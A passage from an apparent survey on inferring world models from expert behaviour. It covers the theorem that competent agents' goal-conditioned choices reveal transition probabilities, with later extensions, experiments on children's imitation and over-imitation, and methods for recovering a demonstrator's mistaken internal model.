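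Researchers disagree about whether a learner should plan for the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a learner that must act in a new environment when many rewards fit the expert's behaviour. They argue that picking any one of these rewards is too optimistic and that preparing for the worst can be too conservative, so they plan with an average of the rewards that fit. They average only over rewards, but their objection to excessive caution resembles Wei and colleagues' explanation of why their own method was outperformed on HalfCheetah.

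A world model can also improve through human judgements of whether its predictions look realistic. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) have an evaluator choose the more plausible of two imagined trajectories. The learner then adjusts its dynamics to make the chosen trajectory more probable than the other. They warn against asking which trajectory does the task better, for a reason that closely matches the problem of wishful dynamics. If a model lets an agent pass through walls, the evaluator may prefer the impossible shortcut and so reinforce the error. An evaluator asked which trajectory is more realistic can reject the shortcut without knowing the agent's goal.

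RENEW directs these comparisons to the parts of the model with the most uncertainty. On 10×10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when RENEW's targeting was replaced by uniformly chosen starting points. The evaluator was a program with access to the true dynamics, so these tests didn't measure how reliably people would spot the same errors. Comparisons are also much less informative than observed transitions. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch without targeting uncertain areas, they needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy of a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions.

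## Recovering transition probabilities by giving an agent goals

The methods so far all start from a fixed record of what an expert did. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study a learner that can also give a skilled agent one goal after another and see what the agent would do first for each. They prove that if the agent is competent at enough goals, these first actions determine the transition probabilities of its environment to within a known error.

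Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. This result covers the remaining case, in which the learner infers the world model from a known policy and known goals.

Richens and colleagues asked whether a capable agent needs a world model. Many AI systems learn to act without building an explicit one, which seems to avoid the difficulty of modelling a complicated world. If the theorem applies to such a system, it has still learned the dynamics, because anyone who can query its policy could extract them.

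### Competence as a limit on failure

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function or a discount factor. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, the agent can see the state, and the transition probabilities never change. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes dead ends such as the failed bridge that ended the trip in the first example. From here on, a traveller whose crossing fails lands in shallow water and can walk back to try again.

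A basic goal specifies a set of acceptable states and actions and whether the agent must reach it now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal requires the agent to meet several basic goals in order, and it can allow alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine step by step or finds an engineer and reports the fault. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

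The agent's policy takes the history so far and a goal, and returns a single action. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal ψ of depth n or less,

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × max P(ψ)

where max P(ψ) is the highest probability with which any policy achieves the goal. With δ = 0.2, an agent must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves half the time.

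Unlike the competence assumption behind the earlier methods, this definition assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent performs well across a wide range of goals, which someone could in principle measure, and from this they derive the accuracy of its implicit world model.

### How a choice between two goals brackets a probability

Suppose the learner wants to know how often the bridge fails. The true figure is 60%, and the agent is optimal, so δ is zero. The learner asks the agent to attempt the crossing ten times, walking back after each attempt. If the agent first steps left, it succeeds when the bridge fails at most k times, and if it first steps right, it succeeds when the bridge fails more than k times. The first step doesn't affect the crossings, but it commits the agent to one of these two bets.

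The number of failures in ten attempts follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | At most k failures | More than k failures | Agent's first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | Right |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | Right |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Left |

The learner raises k until the agent first steps left, at k = 6. Dividing 6 by the ten attempts gives an estimated failure probability of 0.6. The step right at k = 5 shows that the true probability is at least 0.55, and the step left at k = 6 shows that it is at most 0.64. The paper's algorithm subtracts half a failure before dividing, which would give 0.55, but this difference shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

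Nothing else about the world affects the choice, because the agent can always get back to the bridge and the goal has no deadline. A good policy therefore completes all ten attempts with probability 1, however long the walk. This lets the learner isolate one transition probability at a time and repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state (2,000 combinations in a world with 20 states and five actions). The learner doesn't have to try every k, because a binary search over 100 attempts takes about seven questions.

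The learner also never needs to see the agent cross the bridge, because it uses only the choice evidence in the agent's first move.

The procedure resembles finding out what odds someone gives a horse by offering them different bets. An agent that reliably takes the better of two bets on the bridge must in some sense know how often the bridge fails, so the theorem is less surprising than its title suggests. The definition of competence covers every goal up to a given depth, including these bets, but the proof needs competence only on this small subset, about one goal for each value of k.

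### The error bound

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the bridge and trying to cross and one for the outcome. The first move adds another, so N attempts require a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. For a transition with true probability p, and any n greater than 1, the theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the ten attempts above, n is 21 and the bound is 0.155. With 100 attempts the bound falls to 0.049, and with 1,000 it falls to 0.015. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, at a rate of O(δ/√n) + O(1/n).

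A less competent agent's switching point is less precise. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take the worse bet if that bet has at least half the chance of the better one. It may then step left as early as k = 5, where the chances are 0.37 for left and 0.63 for right, or still step right at k = 6. The switch can come at 5, 6 or 7, which gives estimates from 0.5 to 0.7. With δ = 0.2, the worse bet would need at least 80% of the better one's chance. It falls well short of that at both k = 5 and k = 6, so the switch stays at 6.

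Greater depth can compensate for an agent's frequent failures. Raising δ from 0 to 0.9 makes the bound about three times as wide, and ten times as many attempts would restore its original width. The bound is least useful for rare events. If the bridge failed once in 100 crossings, the theorem would guarantee a perfect agent's estimate at depth 201 only to within about 0.01, which is too wide to distinguish a 1% risk from none. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent may never have learned such rare transitions.

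### Experiments with simulated agents

The test world had 20 states and five actions, and each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. The agents learned a world model by moving at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, then used it to plan. The extraction program had access only to their choices. It used a simpler version of the algorithm that asks the agent to choose between a run of one outcome and a run of the other, such as ten failures in a row or six safe crossings in a row. The table gives the mean error in the recovered probabilities, averaged over ten agents for each amount of training.

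| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

For the most experienced agents, going from depth 10 to depth 50 nearly halved the error, but going deeper hardly helped. Deeper goals give a more precise estimate of what an agent has learned, but they can't correct its mistakes. In 10,000 steps, an agent would try each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. Estimating a 20% chance from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, so the remaining error was roughly as large as expected from the agent's limited experience.

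Richens and colleagues also related the error to how well the agents performed. For each agent, they found the greatest depth at which its average failure rate was no more than 4%. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that depth, as the theorem's bound does. Agents with lower average failure rates at depth 50 also yielded more accurate models.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee about it. The method worked anyway because the average failure rate was low. But each agent had an explicit transition model and used it to calculate which bet was better, so the extraction program was almost bound to recover something close to that model. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on an agent trained without a model, which is the case that motivated the theorem.

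In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that such uneven competence is normal. They prove that, for any δ below 1, any suboptimal agent that chooses actions from the current state alone will exceed the limit on failure for some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time and give an error bound only for those that pass. In one comparison at n = 100, their bound was 0.67 percentage points, against 5.31 for the general bound of Richens and colleagues. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the theorem of Richens and colleagues also gives a better rate than their general bound when δ is small.

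In a maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door almost optimally. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. The certifying program has to check the agent against the true transition probability or a good estimate of it. It can therefore be used to audit an agent's knowledge, but a learner that already has these probabilities has little reason to recover them from the agent.

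### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The error bound applies only to goals with a depth greater than 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could bound the error for an agent that looks only one step ahead. Even if such an agent is optimal at every goal that its next move must achieve, its policy puts no limit on any individual transition probability.

The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal in that world, so the agent's choices are consistent with it whatever the shared effects are. The probability of a given transition could therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

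Such choices can still help a learner that has other evidence. If the learner has seen how often the chosen action succeeds, it has an upper limit on how often the untried alternatives would succeed, as in the work of Benac and colleagues.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem requires an agent that always gives the same answer to the same question and can see the state. Cifuentes removed both requirements in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (February 2026).

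Randomness allows an agent to perform moderately well without knowing anything. In the bridge example, suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide its first move and then attempts the ten crossings. The chances of the two bets add up to 1, so it succeeds exactly half the time for every k. No policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser meets the standard of δ = 0.5 on these goals with no idea how often the bridge fails. The new theorem therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. For N attempts, its bound is

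|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

As δ approaches 0.5, L grows without limit. The table compares the two bounds for a bridge that fails 60% of the time, with 100 attempts.

| δ | Agent that never randomises | Agent that may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| 0.2 | 0.055 | 0.085 |
| 0.4 | 0.063 | 0.115 |
| 0.49 | 0.069 | 0.174 |
| 0.9 | 0.155 | no bound |

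The learner now has to find the point at which stepping left becomes more probable than stepping right. If it observes only the agent's moves and not their probabilities, it has to repeat each query many times.

The same bound holds when the agent receives only observations and never sees the state, even if its observations are identical everywhere. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually attempt the crossing as many times as the goal requires without ever knowing where it is, so only its first move requires any knowledge.

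The result depends heavily on how the goals are stated. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if they referred to observations instead, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing any of the dynamics. The theorem might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long. The method recovers only the transition probabilities, not the probabilities of observations. Makino and Takeuchi's learner could estimate how reliable hearing is in the tiger problem, but this method could not.

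Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The two bets on ten crossings together cover 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes, and the number doubles with every extra attempt. A goal with only two sequences can also work, such as 17 failures in a row or ten safe crossings in a row. If the bridge fails 60% of the time, an optimal agent prefers the 17 failures, but it would switch to the ten safe crossings if the alternative were 18 failures. Together, these two choices place the failure rate between about 0.591 and 0.601. With such goals, the error shrinks at a rate of O(log n / n).

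The drawback is that the agent will almost never achieve these goals. The chance of 17 failures in a row is about 1.7 in 10,000, and the chance of ten safe crossings is about 1.0 in 10,000. Because δ is relative to the best achievable chance, the agent must choose well between two very unlikely events. A simulated agent can calculate which is more likely, but an agent that learned from experience would have had little practice with either.

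An agent also may not know which environment it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does well in both must reach that state with a different memory in each. Suppose the bridge is safe in one town and fails 60% of the time in another. With the original penalties, crossing is worth 4 points more than the detour in the first town and 2 points less in the second. An agent with the same memory in both towns would cross with the same probability in both, so in one of them it would average at least 1.3 points less than if it always took the better route.

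Yamin and colleagues also show that if the memory is good enough to predict the value of each action for a rich set of test goals, someone could decode the local transition probabilities from it. Such an agent's answers depend on its experience so far as well as its goal. A learner that questioned the agent too early would recover a world model that mixed the two towns.

### Watching an expert pursue one goal

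A learner that can only watch cannot search for the point at which the expert's choice changes. In the original bridge example, suppose the expert is optimal and has no special tastes. Its choice of the detour shows only that the bridge fails at least 40% of the time. If the learner could raise the detour's penalty from its actual 6 points until the expert preferred the bridge, it would see the switch at 8 points and could infer that the bridge fails 60% of the time.

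Repeated choices can partly replace these questions if the expert makes occasional mistakes. A softmax expert with β = 1 takes the detour on 88% of trips when the bridge fails 60% of the time. The logarithm of the odds is 2, so the detour must be worth 2 points more than the bridge, which again gives a failure rate of 60%. The learner gets a precise answer without changing the goal, but it has to assume the softmax rule and a value for β, which the extraction algorithm does not require.

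The learner also no longer knows exactly what the expert wants. When the learner sets the goal itself, it can assume the agent cares only about the probability of success. An expert that strongly dislikes bridges would not count as competent by this standard, because it would accept a lower chance of success to avoid crossing one. The learner could not detect this dislike by watching the expert on a single errand.

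Success at a single goal is also weaker evidence of accurate beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that a safe bridge is weak can still reach the far bank every time by taking a detour. The mistake would show only in goals that depended on the bridge. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent is competent only by the standards of its own world model, their algorithm recovers that model rather than the true dynamics. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent falls short of the assumed competence on a set of goals, one can always construct a wrong world model in which the same behaviour meets the standard.

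The learner is left with a set of inequalities between the values of actions, along with the observed outcomes of the actions the expert took. ITL uses both, but one known goal still leaves most of the dynamics undetermined. Watching the same expert pursue different known goals would add inequalities, and some of them might set upper and lower bounds on the probability the learner needs. Richens and colleagues note a parallel in inverse reinforcement learning, where fully determining a reward requires the expert's optimal policy in several environments.

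## How children and adults learn causes from a demonstrator

People learning to cook or to use a new machine often watch one expert pursue one goal and can't ask for demonstrations of other goals. Psychologists have tested whether learners treat the expert's choices as evidence about how things work. In the bridge example, the surprising choice was to avoid something, but most of these experiments use an extra or awkward action. If a competent person takes trouble over a step that looks pointless, the step may do something the observer doesn't know about.

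### Two liquids and a dying plant

Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum (2009) built a model of this inference in *Cause and Intent* and tested it on adults. In one of their stories, a co-worker at a plant nursery pours a yellow liquid and a blue liquid on some almost-dead flowers at the same time. By the end of the day, the flowers are growing again. The outcome doesn't show which liquid worked. But a co-worker who knew that one liquid was enough would have had no reason to pour the other, so both are probably necessary.

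The model combines choice evidence and transition evidence. If S is the causal structure, A the demonstrator's actions, E the events that follow and U what the demonstrator wants, then

P(S, U | A, E) ∝ P(E | A, S) × P(A | S, U) × P(S) × P(U)

The first factor is the transition evidence. The second is the choice evidence, from a softmax demonstrator who gains reward for each event she wants and loses some for each action. The same S appears in both factors because Goodman and colleagues assume that the demonstrator knows the true causal structure. The observer must also infer her goals, so this is joint estimation, but the rewards are much simpler than in SERD because the demonstrator either wants an event or doesn't, and every action reduces her reward by the same amount.

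Goodman and colleagues set the reward at 6, the penalty for each action at 1 and the strength of each cause at 0.85. Suppose also that β is 1, that the co-worker can use either liquid, both or neither, and that the observer knows she wants to revive the flowers. If only the yellow liquid works, using it alone is worth 0.85 × 6 − 1 = 4.1 and using both is worth 3.1, so she would use both with probability 0.26. The table starts from equal prior probabilities for four explanations.

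| What revives the flowers | Probability she uses both | Probability they recover | Posterior from outcome alone | Posterior from outcome and choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow only | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Blue only | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Either one | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Both together | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Prior knowledge can outweigh the co-worker's choice. If the observer had initially considered "yellow only" ten times as likely as each of the others, the posterior would be 0.64 for "yellow only" and 0.22 for "both together".

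In the experiment, fifteen people from the MIT community each read nine stories about mechanical, biological or chemical events and divided $100 in bets among five explanations (the four above and "unrelated"). Each story had three versions. In the nursery story, the co-worker poured both liquids on the flowers, the reader found the liquids and poured them, or the co-worker drank the yellow liquid and poured the blue one.

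When the co-worker poured both, participants bet significantly more on "both together" than on any other explanation. They bet less on it when they did the pouring themselves, and no longer bet significantly more on it than on "either one". They also bet less on it when one of the actions was an implausible cause. Participants' plausibility ratings explained 43% of the variation in these bets across the two co-worker versions, so prior knowledge had a graded effect.

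This is good evidence that adults can make the inference when a story sets it up. The statistical tests treat the 45 answers in each condition as independent, but only 15 people gave them, so the results are probably less certain than the tests suggest.

### The lamp and the forehead

Researchers study what infants learn from a demonstration by looking at what they copy. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002), infants watched an adult lean forward and switch on a lamp with her forehead. For 13 infants, the adult's hands were free. For another 14, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. When the infants were given the lamp a week later, 69% of the first group copied the head action, compared with 21% of the second.

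The softmax formula may explain why it should matter whether the adult's hands are free. If they are free and she uses her forehead, she has passed over the easier action, so using the forehead may have some advantage. If she is holding a blanket, she can't easily use her hands, so her choice gives the infant little evidence about whether hands would work. Gergely and colleagues interpreted the results in much the same way.

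The percentages correspond to nine infants in one group and three in the other, which are small numbers on which to base a claim about infant reasoning. All the infants also touched the lamp with their hands, so those who copied the head action had not ruled out using their hands.

The explanation is also disputed. According to the Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking*, researchers in Leipzig repeated the study and concluded that distraction probably caused the difference. For example, fewer infants might have noticed what the adult did with her head when she was clutching a blanket. They would then have copied her less without reasoning about her options. To separate the explanations, an experiment has to vary how distracting the adult looks without changing whether her hands are free.

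### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children often copy steps that are visibly useless, which psychologists call over-imitation. Goodman and colleagues describe an experiment by Horner and Whiten in which an adult took a prize from a transparent box after some unnecessary actions, such as touching the top with a rod. Children repeated all the actions, while chimpanzees in a similar experiment left out the useless action.

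Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, proposed that children copy an adult's unnecessary steps because they come to believe the steps are necessary. In their view, children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as information about how the object works.

In one study, researchers tried to make copying as unattractive as possible. First, they trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, for example by tapping a jar with a feather and then unscrewing the lid, and praised the children for recognising that the feather was unnecessary. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle object, again with a useless step. Before leaving the room, he told the child to get the turtle out however they liked.

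Many children still copied the useless step. Lyons and colleagues compared them with 62 children who had the same training but never saw anyone open the puzzle objects. On the three objects, the odds of performing the useless step were 147, 22 and 5 times as high among the children who had watched. The watchers who had done best in training copied as often as the rest.

The children did not copy every detail. On one object, the adult turned a wire basket by an awkward handle on top. Of the children who copied the turn, 78% found an easier way to do it. Turning the basket had no effect, but making the step easier instead of skipping it makes sense if they thought the basket had to turn.

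Lyons and colleagues then tested whether the children were just playing along. They told each child that the experiment was over. The experimenter, apparently in a hurry, asked the child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying fell substantially on one object but was still four times as common as among children who had not seen the demonstration. It did not fall significantly on the other two.

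In another test, the experimenter warned 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what was necessary. They copied about as often as unwarned children. However, the warned children were split between two objects, so these comparisons could have missed a moderate effect. On one object, a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance only about 10% of the time.

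The final test used an object in two halves, with the useless action on one half and the useful action on the other. Children copied the useless action much more often when a connector joined the halves than when there was a gap between them. Even young infants expect objects to affect each other only by contact, so Lyons and colleagues concluded that the gap stopped the children from seeing the useless action as a cause.

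Goodman and colleagues agree that children who over-imitate have inferred a cause, but they don't think this requires a special automatic process. Children know less than adults about how boxes work, so they are closer to the observer in the flower example who started with equal priors and for whom the demonstrator's choice settled the question. The need for contact is one of the few things they already believe strongly. On this view, the chimpanzees learned from outcomes without considering what the demonstrator knew. A preprint listed by Brown University reports a similar contrast with capuchin monkeys, in which only children combined social and physical information when deciding what to copy.

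### A demonstrator who doesn't know how the toy works

If children reason this way, they should copy less from someone who is only guessing. In *Children's imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) tested this with toys that played music.

In their first experiment, a demonstrator told 81 children, aged between about three and a half and just under six, that she didn't know how to make the toy work. She then tried five sequences of three actions, performing each one twice. Each child saw one of three patterns:

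- The same three actions worked every time, and other sequences failed.
- The successful sequences began with different actions but shared the last two, and sequences without this pair failed.
- The sequences were the same as in the second pattern, but all of them worked. They all ended with the same action.

In the second experiment, a demonstrator told another 27 children that she was going to show them how the toy worked, then showed them the second pattern. The table gives the number of children, out of 27 in each row, who made each kind of first attempt.

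| Demonstrator and pattern | All three actions | Last two only | Last one only | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, same three actions worked | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Naive, successes shared last two | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Naive, everything worked | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Teacher, successes shared last two | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The children paid attention to outcomes. After the second pattern, seven of those who had watched the naive demonstrator performed only the last two actions, although nobody had shown them that pair on its own. None of the children with a teacher did this.

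Buchsbaum and colleagues explain the difference by how the demonstrator chooses what to show. If she tries sequences at random, the child can learn about the toy only from the outcomes, not from her choices. If she is a helpful teacher, she picks demonstrations that lead the child towards the correct explanation. If two actions had been enough, she could have shown just those two, so the fact that she didn't is a reason to think all three are necessary. The learner treats a missing demonstration as evidence, as Benac and colleagues do with treatments that clinicians never gave.

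The teacher and the naive demonstrator differed in both knowledge and intention to teach, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The researchers also reused the naive group from the first experiment instead of assigning children to the two demonstrators at random. The number of children who copied a whole sequence rose only from 10 with the naive demonstrator to 14 with the teacher. The clearer change was that no child who watched the teacher shortened the sequence.

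The researchers also fitted a model to the first experiment and used it to predict the second. In the fitted model, a three-action sequence has a 31% prior probability of being a cause, compared with 10% for two actions and 3% for one. The researchers suggest that children expect adults not to waste actions, even when the adult seems not to know how the toy works. But they estimated this preference for longer sequences from what the children copied, so any other motive for copying whole sequences would also have increased the estimate.

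Goodman and colleagues cite work by Kushnir, Wellman and Gelman in which preschoolers learned more about causes from a knowledgeable person's deliberate actions than from those of someone without that knowledge. *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping 'over-imitation'* describes an experiment in which children aged four to seven saw one person use an inefficient method and another use a more efficient one. Only the six- and seven-year-olds copied more when they knew that someone had taught the inefficient person. Younger children may notice what one demonstrator knows but be unable to weigh it against someone else's better method.

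Trust in a teacher can also prevent learning. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching speeds up learning by limiting the explanations children consider, which is a disadvantage when the teacher has left something out.

### Copying for social reasons

A child may also copy a useless step while knowing that it does nothing. Some psychologists think children copy to be like the demonstrator or to get on with them. Others think children see the step as part of a convention, like using only the feet to move a football. In the terms used for learning algorithms, both explanations attribute the copying to the child's reward rather than to a change in the child's world model, just as a dislike of bridges would explain the detour.

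Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate*, tried to tell these explanations apart. They tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds on three games. In one, the experimenter turned a clock hand on a separate box, a step that had no effect, and then released a marble that rang a bell. She told half the children that she was going to ring the bells. She first showed the rest how the bell rang, then introduced the whole sequence as "daxing".

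After the children had played, a puppet played twice, once with the useless step and once without it. The bell rang both times. A child who had copied the step only because it seemed necessary should then have stopped. Copying fell significantly, but all but one child still copied the step in at least one game.

The children also objected 29% of the times the puppet left the step out, and hardly ever when it included the step. They objected more often when the experimenter had called the game daxing, and some protested even after the bell had rung. A child who mistakenly believed the step was needed to ring the bell would have no reason to object once it had rung.

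Keupp and colleagues conclude that children were following what they took to be a rule. This best explains the protests, but it may not apply to every child who copied. Copying dropped after the puppet's turn, which suggests that some children had believed the step was necessary. The rate of copying also didn't differ significantly between the daxing and bell-ringing versions, so the emphasis on a convention affected the children's judgements of the puppet more than their own actions.

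The separate box also makes these results hard to reconcile with those of Lyons and colleagues, who found that children mostly ignored a useless action on a disconnected object. Evidently, children can copy an action that has no plausible physical connection to the result, at least when an adult presents it as part of a game.

Speidel (2020) reported that preschoolers watched a video of an efficient two-step solution to a puzzle box and imitated it. They then watched a four-step version with unnecessary actions and copied those too, although they already knew an efficient method. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* used familiar objects that required little causal reasoning, and 62% of the children still copied an unnecessary action at least once. Children who copied an action rated it as more irrational than children who didn't, so they had not mistaken it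 for a cause. Children therefore sometimes copy for social reasons, but the causal explanation of copying mainly concerns unfamiliar objects, where children have more to learn.

Age is a more general problem for Goodman and colleagues' explanation. If children over-imitate because they know little about how things work, they should do it less as they get older. In Speidel's experiments, over-imitation increased between the ages of two and a half and five. Ordinary imitation increased as well, so the older children may just have been better at copying. Over-imitation also increased with age among the school-age children. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites earlier findings that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do. Adults are unlikely to know less than preschoolers about simple tools, so their copying probably has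 other causes.

There is also evidence against a purely social explanation. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of over-imitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the demonstrator. Keupp and colleagues also describe later experiments by Lyons's group in which children kept copying useless steps even when the wasted time could make them lose a competition. A child who wanted to win would have little reason to copy these steps unless they seemed necessary or were hard to leave out.

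Children may copy for different reasons at different stages. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied helpful and antisocial demonstrators equally at first, but preferred the helpful ones once they knew of more than one solution. An unpleasant demonstrator is still a source of information for a child who knows only one way to open a box, but choosing whose method to use can become a social decision once the child knows several. The more recent *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* similarly describes children as copying differently depending on whether they are learning a practical skill or a social convention.

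## When the demonstrator's model is the wrong one

Some methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the observer knows the true dynamics, and treat surprising actions as evidence of what the demonstrator mistakenly believes. An adult reasons this way after seeing a child tap a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The adult knows how lids work, so he concludes that the child probably has the wrong idea and doesn't copy the tapping. In the bridge example, the observer knows that the bridge is safe and concludes that a traveller who keeps taking the detour thinks it is weak.

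### A monkey's model of a cursor

In *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) found that a primate using a brain-machine interface had an inaccurate model of the system it was controlling. Most earlier research on control had assumed that whoever controls a system knows its dynamics perfectly. The interface converted the animal's recorded neural activity into cursor movements. The animal saw the cursor with a short delay, so it had to predict the cursor's current position using its own model of how its neural activity moved the cursor. That model explained the animal's neural signals significantly better than the true dynamics did.

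In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) measured how much this mismatch mattered. Electrodes in the motor cortex of two rhesus monkeys recorded an average of 26 neuronal units in one and 39 in the other, each unit being a neuron or a small group of them. The interface set the cursor's velocity by

v = Bu + b

where u lists how often each unit has just fired, B contains the push that each unit gives the cursor, and b is a constant. The researchers chose B and b, so they knew the true dynamics exactly. The monkey's internal model has a similar form, but with its own values.

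The method estimates those values by starting from the last cursor position the monkey could have seen, about a tenth of a second earlier. It applies a candidate model to the neural commands since then to compute the position and velocity the monkey expects. It then assumes the monkey aims straight at the target from the expected position, and selects the model under which the neural commands point most directly from that position to the target. Like the softmax rule, this assumption links a known goal and a set of beliefs to the actions they should produce.

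One mistaken model can produce both good and bad movements. Suppose two units drive a cursor along a line at a true velocity of u₁ + u₂, but the monkey's model is 1.5u₁ + 0.5u₂. If both units fire 10 times, the true and expected velocities are both 20. If they fire 4 and 16 times, the cursor still moves at 20, but the monkey expects 14. An observer who sees only the cursor can't tell these cases apart. When Golub and colleagues fitted models to the cursor's velocity instead of the neural activity, the models no longer explained the errors.

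In the analysis of neural activity, mismatch between the monkeys' models and the real interface explained about 65% of the cursor's aiming errors (70% in one monkey and 59% in the other) on trials that the researchers had not used to fit the models. The monkeys reached nearly every target, on average in under a second. But on trials where the cursor wandered, their neural activity would usually have sent it straight to the target if the interface had worked as they expected.

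### Testing whether the model is really the monkey's

The 65% figure alone doesn't prove that the monkeys held these beliefs. The researchers calibrated the interface on only 40 to 50 trials, so a new mapping, fitted to make neural activity point at the targets, might reduce the errors just by filtering out noise better.

Golub and colleagues tested this by simulating monkeys that understood the interface correctly but produced noisy commands, with noise matched to the real recordings. For these simulated monkeys, errors were larger under the fitted model than under the true mapping, the opposite of the real result. The fitted models also implied sensible speeds, although the method assumes nothing about speed. According to the models, the monkeys intended the cursor to be steadier before each movement than it actually was, and faster once the movement began.

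The most convincing evidence comes from 36 experiments in which the researchers changed the interface partway through, for example by rotating the direction in which half the units pushed the cursor by 60 degrees. The monkey's estimated model gradually shifted towards the new mapping, and shifted back when the researchers restored the old one. Random noise would not be expected to follow these changes. But only one of the two monkeys took part in these experiments, and several accounts of how a monkey tracks the cursor fitted the data about equally well. The evidence that the monkey misjudges what each unit does is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular account of how it predicts the cursor's position.

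### Fitting a user's beliefs from ordinary actions

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred beliefs from ordinary actions such as button presses. Their method did not need the linear dynamics or quadratic reward that the 2013 method required. They assumed that a person follows the softmax rule with β = 1, using action values computed from the dynamics the person believes in. Unlike the SERD experiments, theirs kept the believed dynamics separate from the true dynamics, which they assumed were known.

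Their method adjusts two things together: the action values Q and the believed dynamics T. The values have to make the person's choices probable, and they also have to be values that someone with those beliefs would calculate. The Bellman error measures how far they are from meeting the second requirement:

δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

It is zero when the value of an action equals the reward and future value that the person expects from it. The method minimises

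−Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum covers the recorded choices. The second covers every state and action, or a sample of them if the states are continuous, and ρ sets how heavily violations count. Because Q and T change together, the program, unlike SERD, doesn't have to solve a complete planning problem for each candidate model.

Suppose the traveller in the bridge example takes the detour on 88% of trips. Values of 4 for the detour and 2 for the bridge fit these choices best. If the bridge is safe under T, its value should be 8. The Bellman error is then 2 − 8 = −6, which adds 18ρ to the quantity being minimised. Changing the believed failure rate to 60% removes this penalty. The estimate is the same even if all of the traveller's few crossings succeeded, because the method uses the choices and not their outcomes.

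The calculation works only because the observer knows the rewards, since a 6-point dislike of bridges would remove the penalty equally well. Reddy and colleagues therefore fit the beliefs on training tasks with known rewards, such as reaching a marked target. They found that the correct beliefs were usually too difficult to learn when the rewards were unknown.

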